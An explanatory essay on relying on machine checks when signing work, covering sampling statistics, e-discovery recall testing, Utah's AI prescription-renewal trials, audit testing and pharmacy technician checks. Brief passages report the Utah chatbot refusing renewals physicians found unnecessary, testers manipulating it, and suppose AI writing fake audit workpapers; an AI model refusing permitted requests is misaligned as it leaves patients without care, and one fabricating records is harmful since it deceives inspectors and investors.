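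Few of the items that professionals sign can be stated as theorems. Nobody can write a theorem that a patient has no tumour, for example. A programmer, however, could have a checker prove that every invoice total equals the sum of its lines, and would then not have to read the code to confirm this. The proof would hold even if the tax rate were wrong, so she would still need to think of checking the rate.

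### Whether a signer may rely on a machine

Some people object that an AI check cannot discharge a duty that the law or a profession places on a person, because a signer who hasn't looked at the work has no findings of her own to report. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Position* that when AI evaluates AI, it measures the models' internal states rather than whether the answer is true, so repeating the check will not catch an error built in by training.

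People who sign off on work already rely on instruments. For example, a cytotechnologist may call a Pap slide normal after looking only at the areas that an FDA-approved machine selected. She must use the machine within its limits but doesn't have to repeat its work.

The reply is right in principle, but it depends on two conditions. First, the rules governing the signature must allow the signer to rely on the instrument. In the United States, the rules for radiology reports still require the radiologist to read the images. Second, someone must have validated the instrument for the job. Most AI code review fails this second condition, because only 22% of respondents to LeadDev's survey said their organisations track the defects that reach users, and organisations that don't track them can't know what their AI reviewers miss.

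Validating an AI checker would require at least the following:

- **Known answers.** Competent people decide which test items contain serious errors before they see the AI's verdicts. Agreement between two checkers is not enough. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that two checkers that approve everything agree 100% of the time.
- **The writer's own errors.** The test has to use mistakes that the AI writer actually makes on the organisation's own work. Planted errors, or errors by people, could produce the 10% miss rate when the true one is 60%.
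- **Enough errors.** If 2% of items are defective, a random sample of 100 contains about two defects, and missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak suggests including extra defective and borderline items and then reweighting the results (the next section deals with sample sizes).
- **False alarms and the signer's response.** The organisation needs to know how much time the signer spends on false alarms, and whether she still catches errors in items that the AI has approved.
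- **A limit fixed in advance.** The people who answer for the work decide what miss rate they will accept, and for which kinds of item, before they see the results.
- **Repetition.** A new version of either the writer or the checker can change which errors they share, so the organisation has to repeat the test after each update and keep checking some of the cleared items in between.

If a validated checker clears an item, the signer can truthfully say that it did and that she accepts responsibility for relying on the check, but not that she examined the item herself.

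## Checking a sample instead of every item

An organisation that lets an AI checker clear items unread still needs to know how many errors get through. It can find out by having a person examine some of the cleared items. Manufacturers have long handled deliveries of parts this way, and statisticians call the method acceptance sampling. It has four steps:

1. Decide what counts as an error and what error rate in the batch would be tolerable.
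2. Draw items at random, so that every item has the same chance of selection.
3. Have a competent reviewer examine each of them in full.
4. Accept the batch if the number of errors is no higher than a limit fixed in advance. Otherwise examine every item, or send the batch back.

### How many items to check

Suppose a fraction p of the items in a large batch contain an error. One random item is sound with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n random items are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and a sample of 300, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If a reviewer finds no errors in 300 items, statisticians call 1% the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate, because a rate of 1% or more would produce an error-free sample at most 5% of the time.

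To get the bound for any sample size, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so:

95% upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 / n

This is what it costs in reviewer time at five minutes an item:

| Items checked, no errors found | Reviewer hours | Upper bound on error rate | Errors that a million items could still contain |
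|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 250 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 2,500 | 0.01% | 100 |

The formula omits batch size, which hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of the batch. To rule out an error rate of 1%, a reviewer needs about 260 clean items from a batch of 1,000, and about 300 from a batch of a million. One person who reviews for five hours a day can check 300 items in a week and vouch for the error rate of the whole million, while reading them all would take about 67 years.

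But the million items may still contain 10,000 errors, and the reviewer knows nothing about any unread item except that it came from a batch with a low error rate.

Many rules, such as the 10% rescreen of normal Pap slides, set the sample as a percentage instead. A percentage gives weak evidence about small batches and wastes time on large ones. If 10 items sampled from a batch of 100 are all clean, the batch's error rate could still be as high as about 25%. Reviewing 10% of a million items would take more than 8,000 hours.

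Requiring a sample with no errors also means rejecting some good batches. A batch with an error rate of only 0.1% would fail a 300-item test 26% of the time. If the organisation allows one error, it needs a sample of about 475 to keep the same 1% bound. Checking that sample takes 40 hours instead of 25, but the batch with a 0.1% error rate then fails only 8% of the time.

The formula also gives the size of a validation test for an AI checker, except that n counts only the items with errors. To show that a checker misses no more than 10% of errors, testers must give it 30 faulty items and see it catch them all. If 2% of items are faulty, testers would have to review about 1,500 random items (125 hours) to find those 30.

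### Testing what the software threw away

Lawyers have used samples to check machine-assisted work for more than a decade. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of emails and files for relevant documents. With technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from these examples to rank the rest. Lawyers discard the documents below a cut-off without reading them. A federal court in New York approved the method in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), and the English High Court did so in *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property* (2016).

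The main measure is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found. Nobody knows how many relevant documents there are, so the lawyers read a random sample of the discarded documents and estimate how many relevant ones the review missed. The share of discarded documents that are relevant is called the elusion rate.

Suppose a review finds 80,000 relevant documents and discards 900,000. Lawyers read 3,000 of the discards and find 30 that are relevant, an elusion rate of 1%. At that rate, the review missed about 9,000 relevant documents, so recall is 80,000 ÷ 89,000, or about 90%. Because of chance in the sample, recall could be anywhere from 86% to 93%.

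A low elusion rate does not show that a review found most of the relevant documents. If the review had found only 3,000 relevant documents and 0.3% of the discards were relevant, it would have missed about 2,700, nearly half of the total. It would be true but very misleading for a lawyer to report only that 99.7% of the discards were irrelevant.

A 2018 order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a price-fixing case in Chicago, set out a thorough version of the test. For a review that used the software, the sample consisted of 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that the software had excluded. A lawyer who knew the subject judged all 3,000 without knowing their earlier classifications. Under the order, recall of around 70% to 80% was consistent with an adequate review, but adequacy also depended on what kind of documents the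 review had missed.

With generative AI, lawyers write instructions describing what is relevant, and a language model applies them to each document. The test of the discards works the same way as before because it depends only on the results. Relativity, a company whose software many law firms use for document review, builds a similar sampling step into its generative tool. But lawyers usually improve their instructions by trying them on some documents and correcting the mistakes. Those documents can't also serve as the final test, because the instructions already fit them and recall would look too high.

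Sampling suits this work partly because a lawyer can sign a response to a document request without reading every document. Under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signature certifies that the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry. Some mistakes can also be reversed. If the lawyer hands over a confidential lawyer-client message by mistake, a court order under Rule 502(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence can let the client reclaim it without losing the protection.

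### Checking everything first, then a sample

A new AI system has no track record, so reviewers cannot yet judge how large a sample to check. One solution is staged release, in which people check every item at first and switch to a sample once the results are good enough.

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield, an English law firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, with named solicitors answerable for what the system produces. Philip Young, a founder, said at the time that he was checking every output but planned to move to sampling eventually. The regulator noted that the system would not propose case law, which language models often invent. Small debts are a sensible place to try sampling, since a single bad document can lose the client only a limited sum.

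Utah's trial of prescription renewals involves greater risks. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask a chatbot run by the company Doctronic to renew a prescription. It asks about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, checks a pharmacy database, and either recommends renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The trial covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances. Normally only licensed professionals may authorise renewals, but Utah can temporarily waive such rules under a state programme.

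The signed agreement, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out three phases. The last column applies the formula for a clean sample, assuming one renewal per patient:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Upper bound if they find no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | 1.2% |
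| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | 0.3% |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | 3–6% for a month with 1,000 renewals |

Press accounts differ from the agreement. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, described review of the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would be much stricter than the agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described phase two as a 10% sample, which would be much weaker, because finding no errors in 100 cases does not rule out an error rate of 3%.

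### What Utah has found so far

Fierce Healthcare reported that the trial was still in phase one seven months into the partnership. In the first five months of results, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician found renewal appropriate.

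The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because a second physician could overrule an objection, but nobody rechecked the cases that the first physician had approved. If the first physician missed a dangerous interaction, the case still counted as agreement. To correct for physicians' mistakes in both directions, the company would also have to send some of the approved cases to a second physician.

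The AI also declined to recommend renewal in 28% of cases. Physicians thought 31% of those refusals, or about 9% of all requests, were unnecessary. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the medical board, described this caution as good and reported that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. But an unnecessary refusal can also harm a patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets.

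Doctronic's agreement requires the company to report agreement rates but sets no minimum. Utah set stricter terms for its second trial, in which Legion Health renews psychiatric medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000 before monthly sampling begins. Doctronic's published results would not meet the 98% requirement, even on the more generous count.

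Passing would not prove much either. A company can pass the first test with four disagreements in 250, and the true rate could be as high as 3.6%. With nine disagreements in 1,000, it could be nearly 1.6%. Whether those rates are acceptable depends on how serious the disagreements are. About three months into Doctronic's trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that no disagreement had been rated above "minor-to-moderate risk" and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The absence of incidents is weak evidence of safety while a physician approves every renewal, because the physician may have stopped the unsafe ones.

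The programme has grown anyway. In its presentation to the board, the state mentioned about 40 proposals for new trials. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI had trials, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

### How a sample can mislead

Rare but severe errors are the hardest to find. If the AI makes a potentially fatal mistake once in 10,000 renewals, there is an 88% chance that none will appear among the 1,250 patients in phases one and two. A service that then handled 100,000 renewals a year would make about ten such mistakes in that time.

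The programmer with a hundred billing changes a day has the same problem. She can properly review ten a day, or 200 of the 2,000 that arrive in a month. If all 200 are sound, up to about 1.5% of the changes could still be faulty, which is 30 a month, and any one of them might overcharge every customer. Sampling works best when each error does limited harm, but a single faulty code change can do as much damage as thousands of faulty letters.

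A sample also describes only the system and cases that existed at the time. Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the AI had been too cautious and that the company could adjust it to approve more renewals. That may be an improvement, but the agreement rates from before the adjustment would no longer apply. The company also hopes to add medicines that it left out for safety. After either change, it should check every case again for a while.

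A monthly average can hide a change that happens partway through the month. Suppose the error rate is 0.5% for the first 27 days, then an update raises it to 5% for the last three. The monthly average is 0.95%, just under a 1% limit, even though the error rate has risen tenfold. Drawing part of the sample every day and testing each version of the system separately would reveal the problem much sooner.

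People can spoil the randomness too. A busy reviewer may pick short items, or a manager may draw a new sample when the first one fails. If a batch passes only when a sample of 300 items contains no errors, a batch with a 1% error rate has a 5% chance of passing on one sample, but a 23% chance of passing on at least one of five. The simplest safeguard is to have a computer choose the items after the drafts are finished and to keep the first result.

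Deliberate misuse is hard to catch by sampling. Outside testers found weaknesses in Doctronic's system when they tried to manipulate it, although the state thought harm to typical users was unlikely. A random sample from last month will contain few such attempts if few people made them, and it is little help in predicting what happens once a working trick spreads.

The 3/n formula assumes that the reviewer catches every error in the sample. If she catches only a share s of them, the bound becomes 3 / (n × s). With 300 apparently clean items, catching 80% of errors raises the bound from 1% to 1.25%, and catching 40% raises it to 2.5%. A reviewer may well catch fewer errors if she can see that the AI has approved an item, so there is good reason to hide its verdict, as the order in the chicken case did. Mixing in items with known errors gives an estimate of s.

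The American College of Physicians argued in a joint letter on the Utah trial that agreement between AI and physicians does not by itself show that the tool is safe to use independently. That is right, because the AI and the physician may overlook the same thing, and the physician sees only the information the AI gathered. Following up with patients after renewal would catch some errors that both missed.

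### Sampling the dangerous items more heavily

An organisation can learn more from the same hours of review by dividing items into groups, called strata, and sampling each separately. Doctronic's list includes vitamin D as well as apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 monthly renewals are for blood thinners, and that physicians have 50 hours, enough for 600 reviews. A simple random sample would contain only about 30 blood-thinner renewals. Even if all 30 were sound, the error rate for those drugs could still be nearly 10%.

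If the physicians instead review 300 blood-thinner renewals and 300 others and find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1% for the others and 0.6% for the blood thinners (lower because they have read more than half of that group). The bound for the other drugs is about twice what it would have been if nearly all the reviews had gone to them. This is worthwhile if an error with a blood thinner is much more harmful.

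The organisation must then weight the results by the size of each group. If the physicians found three errors among the 300 blood-thinner renewals they checked and six among the 300 others, the raw rate would be nine in 600, or 1.5%. Scaling up to all 10,000 renewals would give five errors among the 500 blood-thinner renewals and 190 among the other 9,500, an overall rate of 1.95%.

Under the rule that Axios described, physicians would have checked 250 prescriptions in each of the list's nine drug classes, or 2,250 in total. This would have been a form of stratified sampling, so good results for allergy tablets could not have made up for too few checks on blood thinners. It may be sensible to check every one of the most dangerous items.

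### When a signature rules sampling out

A signer who has sampled a batch can honestly say that its error rate is probably below some limit, but not that she examined each item. Sampling is therefore not enough for a US radiologist who must read the images for every report, or for a pharmacist whose signature means that she checked that particular prescription.

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that each prescription refill requires its own reassessment and clinical decision, because a patient may have developed side effects or need a different dose. The state had not consulted the board before launching its trial of AI prescription renewals, and the board asked it to halt the trial. The state refused, as Constantin reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026). In its reply, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) pointed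 out that a physician was still approving every renewal and that the later phases depended on the AI proving safe.

That reply defends phase one, but the board's objection applies mainly to phase three, when no physician will see most renewals. Doctronic's proposal offers a better answer, saying that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the chatbot may ask some patients more questions than their own doctor would. In a fair comparison, physicians would judge a mixture of AI renewals and ordinary ones without knowing which were which. If the ordinary ones were no safer, the case for having a physician approve each renewal would be much weaker.

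The agreement also changes what the prescriber's name means. The state promised not to discipline a provider who relies on the AI and whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, but in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, health-law professor Michelle Mello says courts have not yet worked out how liability applies to the AI. During phase three, a patient who sees a doctor's name on a renewal could reasonably assume that the doctor had looked at it. It would be more honest to name the AI as the source and the company as the responsible party. The agreement already requires telling pharmacists that the AI is the source.

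## Auditing with every transaction tested by machine

Company auditors have long signed opinions based on samples of transactions. Software now lets them test every transaction in an account, which is called full-population testing. With this method, auditors can't miss a suspicious entry because it fell outside the sample, but people have to investigate whatever the software flags.

### What the partner signs

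An audit opinion states that a company's financial statements are fair in all material respects, meaning that they contain no misstatement big or important enough to affect the decisions of someone relying on them. *AS 1000*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), requires the auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance", which is a high level of assurance but not certainty. Unlike a radiologist, who fails a patient by missing one tumour, an auditor can miss many trivial errors and still give a correct opinion.

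The engagement partner has primary responsibility for the audit. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1201*, other team members may help supervise and review the work, but this does not reduce the partner's responsibility. The partner must personally review enough of the documentation to determine that the team carried out the audit as planned, made sound judgments on the important questions, and has evidence for its conclusions.

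The wording of the international standard, ISA 220, separates the partner's own duties from those the team can do. The IAASB's *First-Time Implementation Guide* (2022), written by staff of the board that sets the standard, explains that the partner may assign a task if the standard says the partner "shall take responsibility for" it. Without that phrase, the partner has to do the task personally, although others may supply information. Audit Assistant's *Quality Standards An Outline of ISA 220 revised* lists some of the documents the partner must read.

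| Work | US standards | International standard |
|---|---|---|
| Testing transactions | Team | Team |
| Supervising staff and reviewing their work | Senior members may help | Partner may assign it |
| Deciding whether the team had enough supervision and review | Partner, as part of determining that the audit went as planned | Partner |
| Documentation of significant matters and judgments | Partner must review | Partner must review |
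| Final conclusions | Partner must determine that the evidence supports them | Partner must review the financial statements and the audit report before dating the report |

In the US, the PCAOB's *AS 1220* requires an engagement quality reviewer to also evaluate the team's significant judgments by talking to the partner and the team and reading documents.

As with other supervised work, the partner's time depends more on the number of difficult judgments in the audit than on the number of transactions, if the team brings the right problems to the partner.

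### From the ledger to a list of exceptions

A full-population test has four steps:

1. The team obtains the ledger, the company's record of its accounting entries, usually as a file exported from its accounting system.
2. The team checks that the file is complete. For each account, the opening balance plus the year's entries should equal the closing balance in the financial statements, and there should be no unexplained gaps in the entry numbers.
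3. Software applies a rule or a statistical model to every entry. A rule might compare the quantity on each invoice with the quantity shipped, while a model might score how unusual each entry looks.
4. People investigate the exceptions, which are the entries that the software flags.

Suppose that 40 of a company's two million sales entries are fictitious and that one manager posted them all just after the year ended. A random sample of 300 entries has a 0.6% chance of including at least one of them, but a rule that flags every sale a manager posted after the year-end will list all 40.

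But the software can only compare the data it has. If the manager also created a false shipping record for each sale, a rule that matches invoices to shipments will pass all 40. A person who examined one of them in a sample might ask for the customer's order and find that there wasn't one. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) notes that even after matching every invoice to a shipment, an auditor may need to examine a sample of purchase orders and cash receipts from outside the company.

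Testing every transaction in the ledger also does not reveal a bill that the company never entered, or show whether the managers' estimate of future loan losses is reasonable. That estimate may matter more to investors than any single transaction. Auditors can therefore test 100% of transactions and still miss the main problem.

### Ten thousand exceptions

Suppose a team compares two million customer payments with their invoices, and the software flags 10,000 of them (0.5%) because the amounts differ. At ten minutes each, these exceptions would take about 1,667 hours to investigate, or 333 working days for someone who spends five hours a day on them. Examining a random sample of 300 payments at the same pace would take 50 hours, so testing every payment by machine multiplies the human work by about 33.

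The team can save much of this time by grouping exceptions with a common cause. The PCAOB gives the example of differences between invoices and payments caused by changes in exchange rates. If the customers' contracts allow for these differences and the company has accounted for them correctly, the auditor may be able to deal with them together. Suppose 6,500 of the 10,000 exceptions are of this kind, and the team needs 30 hours to read the contract terms, recalculate every difference by computer and check the accounting.

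The team can also narrow the test by ignoring small differences. If 2,900 of the remaining exceptions are under $500, it has 600 left to examine individually:

| Approach | Exceptions examined individually | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate every exception separately | 10,000 | 1,667 |
| Group the exchange-rate differences | 3,500 | 613 |
| Also ignore differences under $500 | 600 | 130 |

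The team has cut the work by 92%. The partner could receive a short, accurate note stating that software tested all two million payments and staff resolved all 600 exceptions, but the note would omit the decisions that removed the other 9,400.

Grouping relies on the judgment that one cause explains every item in the group. An employee who skims money from foreign customers' payments could easily hide the thefts among 6,500 exchange-rate differences. The recalculation protects against this only if the team individually investigates every difference that the exchange rate does not fully explain.

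The $500 limit depends on a different judgment, that the small differences don't matter even when added together. In this example they could total nearly $1.45 million. If the team considers $1 million material for this company, it can't dismiss them just because each is small. A computer can add them up in seconds, and the team should check the totals by customer and by employee as well as overall. It should also total overpayments and underpayments separately, because a net total near zero could hide large errors in both directions.

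Choosing a limit after seeing the list is riskier still. A team with 130 hours left in its budget may try several limits until the exceptions are few enough to review in that time. The limit then reflects the team's workload rather than the risk of a misstatement. If an AI model scores each entry, the team can do this by moving the cut-off score, and the change can look like a technical setting in the audit file.

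To supervise this properly, the partner needs to see how many exceptions there were at the start, how many each decision removed, why the team made each decision, and whether the team changed the rule after seeing the results. She does not need to read 10,000 exceptions. The team could also examine a random 300 of the 2,900 ignored differences, much as lawyers sample the documents their software discards. This would add 50 hours, for a total of 180, and give the partner some evidence that the limit was safe.

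### What the American rules now require

The PCAOB's 2024 amendments apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For a company that reports by calendar year, the first audit under the amendments covers 2026 and will normally finish in early 2027, so it is too soon to judge their effect. The PCAOB wrote the amendments partly because its inspectors had found auditors who did not properly evaluate flagged items or the reliability of data that companies gave them.

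Auditors who flag items while testing the details of an account should now investigate whether those items, individually or together, indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls. Some firms had asked whether they must examine every flagged item or could take a sample, and the PCAOB left the method to their judgment as long as the evidence is sufficient. It allows auditors to group items in some cases but warns that this may be inappropriate when the items are unrelated.

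An auditor who selects only specific items to test must also assess whether there is a reasonable possibility that the remaining items contain a material misstatement and, if there is, test for it. On a natural reading, a team that examines only the 600 largest differences has to make the same assessment of the 2,900 small ones. Two commenters asked what happens when an auditor modifies an analysis after completing it, but the new paragraphs contain no specific rule for that.

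Another amendment covers information that a company receives from outside, such as customers' orders or bank statements, and passes to the auditor electronically. Because the company could have altered this information, the auditor must find out where it came from and how the company handled it, and then test either the information itself or the company's controls over it. For example, the auditor might compare the orders in the company's system with the originals that customers sent.

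The regulator softened this requirement before it took effect. Under the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), inspectors will not object if an auditor skips the separate testing after concluding that there is no more than a remote possibility that the company made the information unreliable by changing it. This saves auditors some pointless work on low-risk data. However, a full-population test depends entirely on its data, and two million matches prove nothing if someone has altered the records. An auditor who relies heavily on such a test to support an opinion would be unwise to use this exemption without strong evidence.

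These amendments cover auditors' use of software to analyse electronic information, but do not require anyone to use it. None of them deals specifically with AI.

### Whether the tools improve audits

The PCAOB surveyed the evidence in 2024 and found few studies of how analytical software affects audits. A 2020 Australian study it cites found that auditors spent less time on manual work and had more time for important judgments. A qualitative Canadian study from 2023 concluded that large-scale data analysis improves financial reporting. A partner can't tell from either finding whether a particular tool catches more misstatements than the method it replaced.

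In June 2025 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published its *Thematic Review* (2025) of how the largest British firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC, BDO and Forvis Mazars) certify automated tools for use in audits. All six used the tools widely, but none formally measured the tools' effect on audit quality, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025).

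Certifying a tool can show that it does what its designers intended. To learn whether it improves audits, a firm could use the tool and the older method on the same accounts for a year, then compare the misstatements each found and the hours each took. The firm would also have to look for misstatements that came to light later, because both methods may have missed them. This would be expensive, but a firm that signs thousands of opinions could run the comparison on a small share of its audits.

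The need is greater now that firms use AI to do more than flag entries. The FRC's 2026 guidance on generative and agentic AI includes examples in which AI summarises board minutes and reviews contracts to help test revenue, according to ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*. A summary that omits a threatened lawsuit can mislead an auditor, just as a draft radiology report that omits a tumour can mislead a radiologist.

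UK and US regulators still expect people to make the judgments in an audit. The FRC's guidance leaves accountability for audit quality unchanged. The PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, said in September 2026 that AI can do only part of an auditor's job, though he expects it to make accounting stronger (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*).

### How many audits one partner can lead

Suppose a partner has 1,500 hours a year for audits and each audit needs 100 hours of her own work, so she can lead 15. If software halves her team's hours, the team could staff 30 audits, but she would still have time to lead only 15. To lead more, she would have to spend less time on each audit or have fewer difficult judgments to review. Testing every transaction may give her more of these judgments to review, because it can reveal problems that a sample would have missed.

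Neither the US standard on supervision nor ISA 220 sets a maximum number of audits per partner. But ISA 220 requires the partner to determine that the team has enough time, and to act if it does not, according to the UK version, the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 220 (Revised July 2021)*. Some American firms score a partner's capacity when deciding whether to accept or keep a client. PCAOB staff commended this practice, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Shares Good Practices for Auditors on Engagement Acceptance*, but it is effective only if the firm is willing to turn clients away when the partner has no capacity left.

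It is hard to tell from client numbers alone how many clients a partner can take on before quality suffers. One multinational bank can take more of a partner's time than 20 small companies. Firms may also give more clients to their best partners, which would make a heavy workload look harmless. A fairer test would follow the same partners before and after their workload jumped, as Frakes and Wasserman did with patent examiners. A partner's workload might jump, for example, when a colleague retires.

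### BF Borgers

Some workloads are impossible to review properly under any assumptions. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with fraud. The firm's audits and reviews appeared in the public filings of 369 clients between January 2021 and June 2023, and at least 75% of those filings relied on work that did not meet the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

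Borgers was the firm's only audit partner, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. If he had worked 1,800 hours a year on these clients alone, he would have had about 12 hours for each over the two and a half years. Those 12 hours would have had to cover supervising annual audits and, for most public companies, several quarterly reviews.

Borgers had the firm's staff copy the previous period's workpapers, which record what auditors did and found, and change the dates instead of doing new audit work. The papers described planning meetings that never took place. They also falsely stated that Borgers and an engagement quality reviewer had reviewed the work, as Cooley PubCo's *Not just auditor problems* (2024) recounts. One employee used several people's usernames to sign off all the workpapers for an audit within seconds, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC Charges Audit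 Firm BF Borgers with Fraud*.

The SEC found that at least 1,625 filings lacked the required quality review. Borgers and the firm settled without admitting or denying the findings. They paid $14 million in fines, and the SEC barred both from practising before it as accountants.

BF Borgers's files showed a plan, a partner's review and an independent second review for each audit, but the firm had produced these records by copying, which left nearly identical papers from one year to the next. Investors could see only the signed report, and the PCAOB observes that they generally cannot tell how well an auditor has done the work behind it. A firm that wanted to do the same today could have AI write new, plausible workpapers for every client. An inspector would then have to look outside the file, for instance by asking the client whether the planning meeting happened.

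## Handing the final prescription check to a technician

The international audit standard separates what a partner must do personally from what the team may do. American pharmacy regulators have similarly divided the pharmacist's approval of a prescription, after testing whether lower-paid technicians could do part of it as well as pharmacists.

A pharmacist who approves a prescription makes a clinical judgement that the drug and dose suit the patient. She also verifies the product by confirming that the container holds the right pills in the right strength and quantity. Under tech-check-tech, a trained pharmacy technician verifies the product after another technician fills the container. The pharmacist still makes the clinical judgement for every prescription, confirms that staff entered it correctly in the computer, and counsels the patient.

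Handing the final check to a technician can add only a limited amount of capacity. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which pharmacists spent 30% to 48% of their time verifying and dispensing medicines. If technicians took over all of that work, and a pharmacist's other work took as long per prescription as before, she could approve 43% to 92% more prescriptions. The real gain would be smaller, because she would have to recheck some of the technicians' work.

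### How a technician qualifies

*Advancing Community Pharmacy Practice* (Andreski, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes how Wisconsin tested the arrangement in community pharmacies in 2017. A technician needed six months with the organisation and either 2,000 hours of experience or an accredited training course. After further training, she verified 1,000 prescriptions. A pharmacist rechecked them all, and she qualified only if she had got at least 99.8% right. After she qualified, a pharmacist rechecked at least 5% of her work every day.

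Only pharmacists could verify medicines that the pharmacy had compounded or reconstituted, or prescriptions that it mailed or delivered. Technicians also had to hand over to a pharmacist any prescription for which someone had overridden the computer, for example because a product code had changed.

Iowa's 2019 rules, in the Iowa Administrative Code's *Technology-Assisted Technician Product Verification Programs* (2025), rely heavily on barcodes. A scanner compares the code on the stock bottle with the product entered for the prescription, and only a pharmacist may override a mismatch. Each pharmacy must list the drugs that its technicians may not verify. The computer must record who did each step, and each person is responsible for their own part, so nobody has to claim to have done a check that someone else did.

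The scanner cannot catch a mistake in the original entry. If someone types the wrong drug, the bottle will match the entry and the patient will get the wrong drug. Iowa therefore leaves the data-entry check with the pharmacist. Anyone who divides an approval has to assign steps like this explicitly, or each checker may assume the other has done them.

### Accuracy in hospitals and pharmacies

The early evidence came from hospitals. *Accuracy of technicians and pharmacists in identifying dispensing errors* (Ness, Sullivan and Stergachis, 1994) covered three hospitals in Washington State, where pharmacists checked drawers of single doses for three months, and then specially trained technicians did so for three months. Investigators independently rechecked a random sample from each period. *Evaluating the accuracy of technicians and pharmacists in checking unit dose medication* (Ambrose, Saya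 and colleagues, 2002) compared 29 pharmacists with 41 technicians at two hospitals in Los Angeles County, under a waiver from the state pharmacy board.

Iowa then tried the arrangement for refills at seven community pharmacies between June 2014 and December 2015. Iowa Pharmacy Association's *A Pharmacy Pilot or Demonstration Research Project for a New Practice Model* (2016) reports the results. In the table, the Wisconsin figures come from 13 pharmacies:

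| Study | Items rechecked, pharmacists | Items rechecked, technicians | Errors per 10,000, pharmacists | Errors per 10,000, technicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington State hospitals | 49,718 | 55,470 | 22 | 9 |
| Los Angeles County hospitals | Not in the published summary | Not in the published summary | 48 | 11 |
| Iowa pharmacies | 5,565 | 5,950 | 27 | 55 |
| Wisconsin pharmacies | 12,891 | 27,447 | 16 | 1 |

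In Washington State, technicians missed far fewer errors than pharmacists did, including fewer potentially serious ones (about 16, compared with about 27). Potentially serious errors made up a somewhat larger share of those the technicians missed (32.0%, compared with 25.2% for pharmacists).

Iowa is the exception, with an error rate twice as high when technicians did the final check. The association emphasised that the difference was not statistically significant and concluded that safety had most likely not suffered. But the study covered only seven pharmacies and could easily have missed a real difference. Most of the errors came from one pharmacy that struggled with the new arrangement. Without that pharmacy, the technicians' rate was 22 per 10,000. More than half of the technicians' errors involved safety caps.

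The trend in Iowa is more reassuring than the average. Technicians made 11 errors in 1,029 refills in the first four months and none in 1,217 in the last four. The 3/n rule puts their later error rate below about 0.25%, close to the pharmacists' 0.27%. A pharmacy that adopts the arrangement should probably recheck much more of the work at the beginning.

### What an accuracy of 99.8% can hide

Most of these studies measured accuracy, which depends heavily on how well the first technician filled the containers. If 998 of 1,000 are right, a checker who approves all of them without looking is 99.8% accurate and would pass Wisconsin's test. The share of errors the checker catches is much more informative. *Review of Tech-Check-Tech* (Wilson, 2002) includes ten studies comparing technicians with pharmacists, but only two gave this share. In those two, technicians caught 97% of errors and pharmacists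 caught 94%.

Researchers can measure detection directly by planting errors. Andreski and colleagues cite a 1991 study at three Minnesota hospitals in which technicians checked carts containing artificial errors and were at least 99.94% accurate. But accuracy can still mislead, because someone who misses one of five errors planted among 1,000 doses is 99.9% accurate despite missing a fifth of the errors. People may also check more carefully during a test than in ordinary work.

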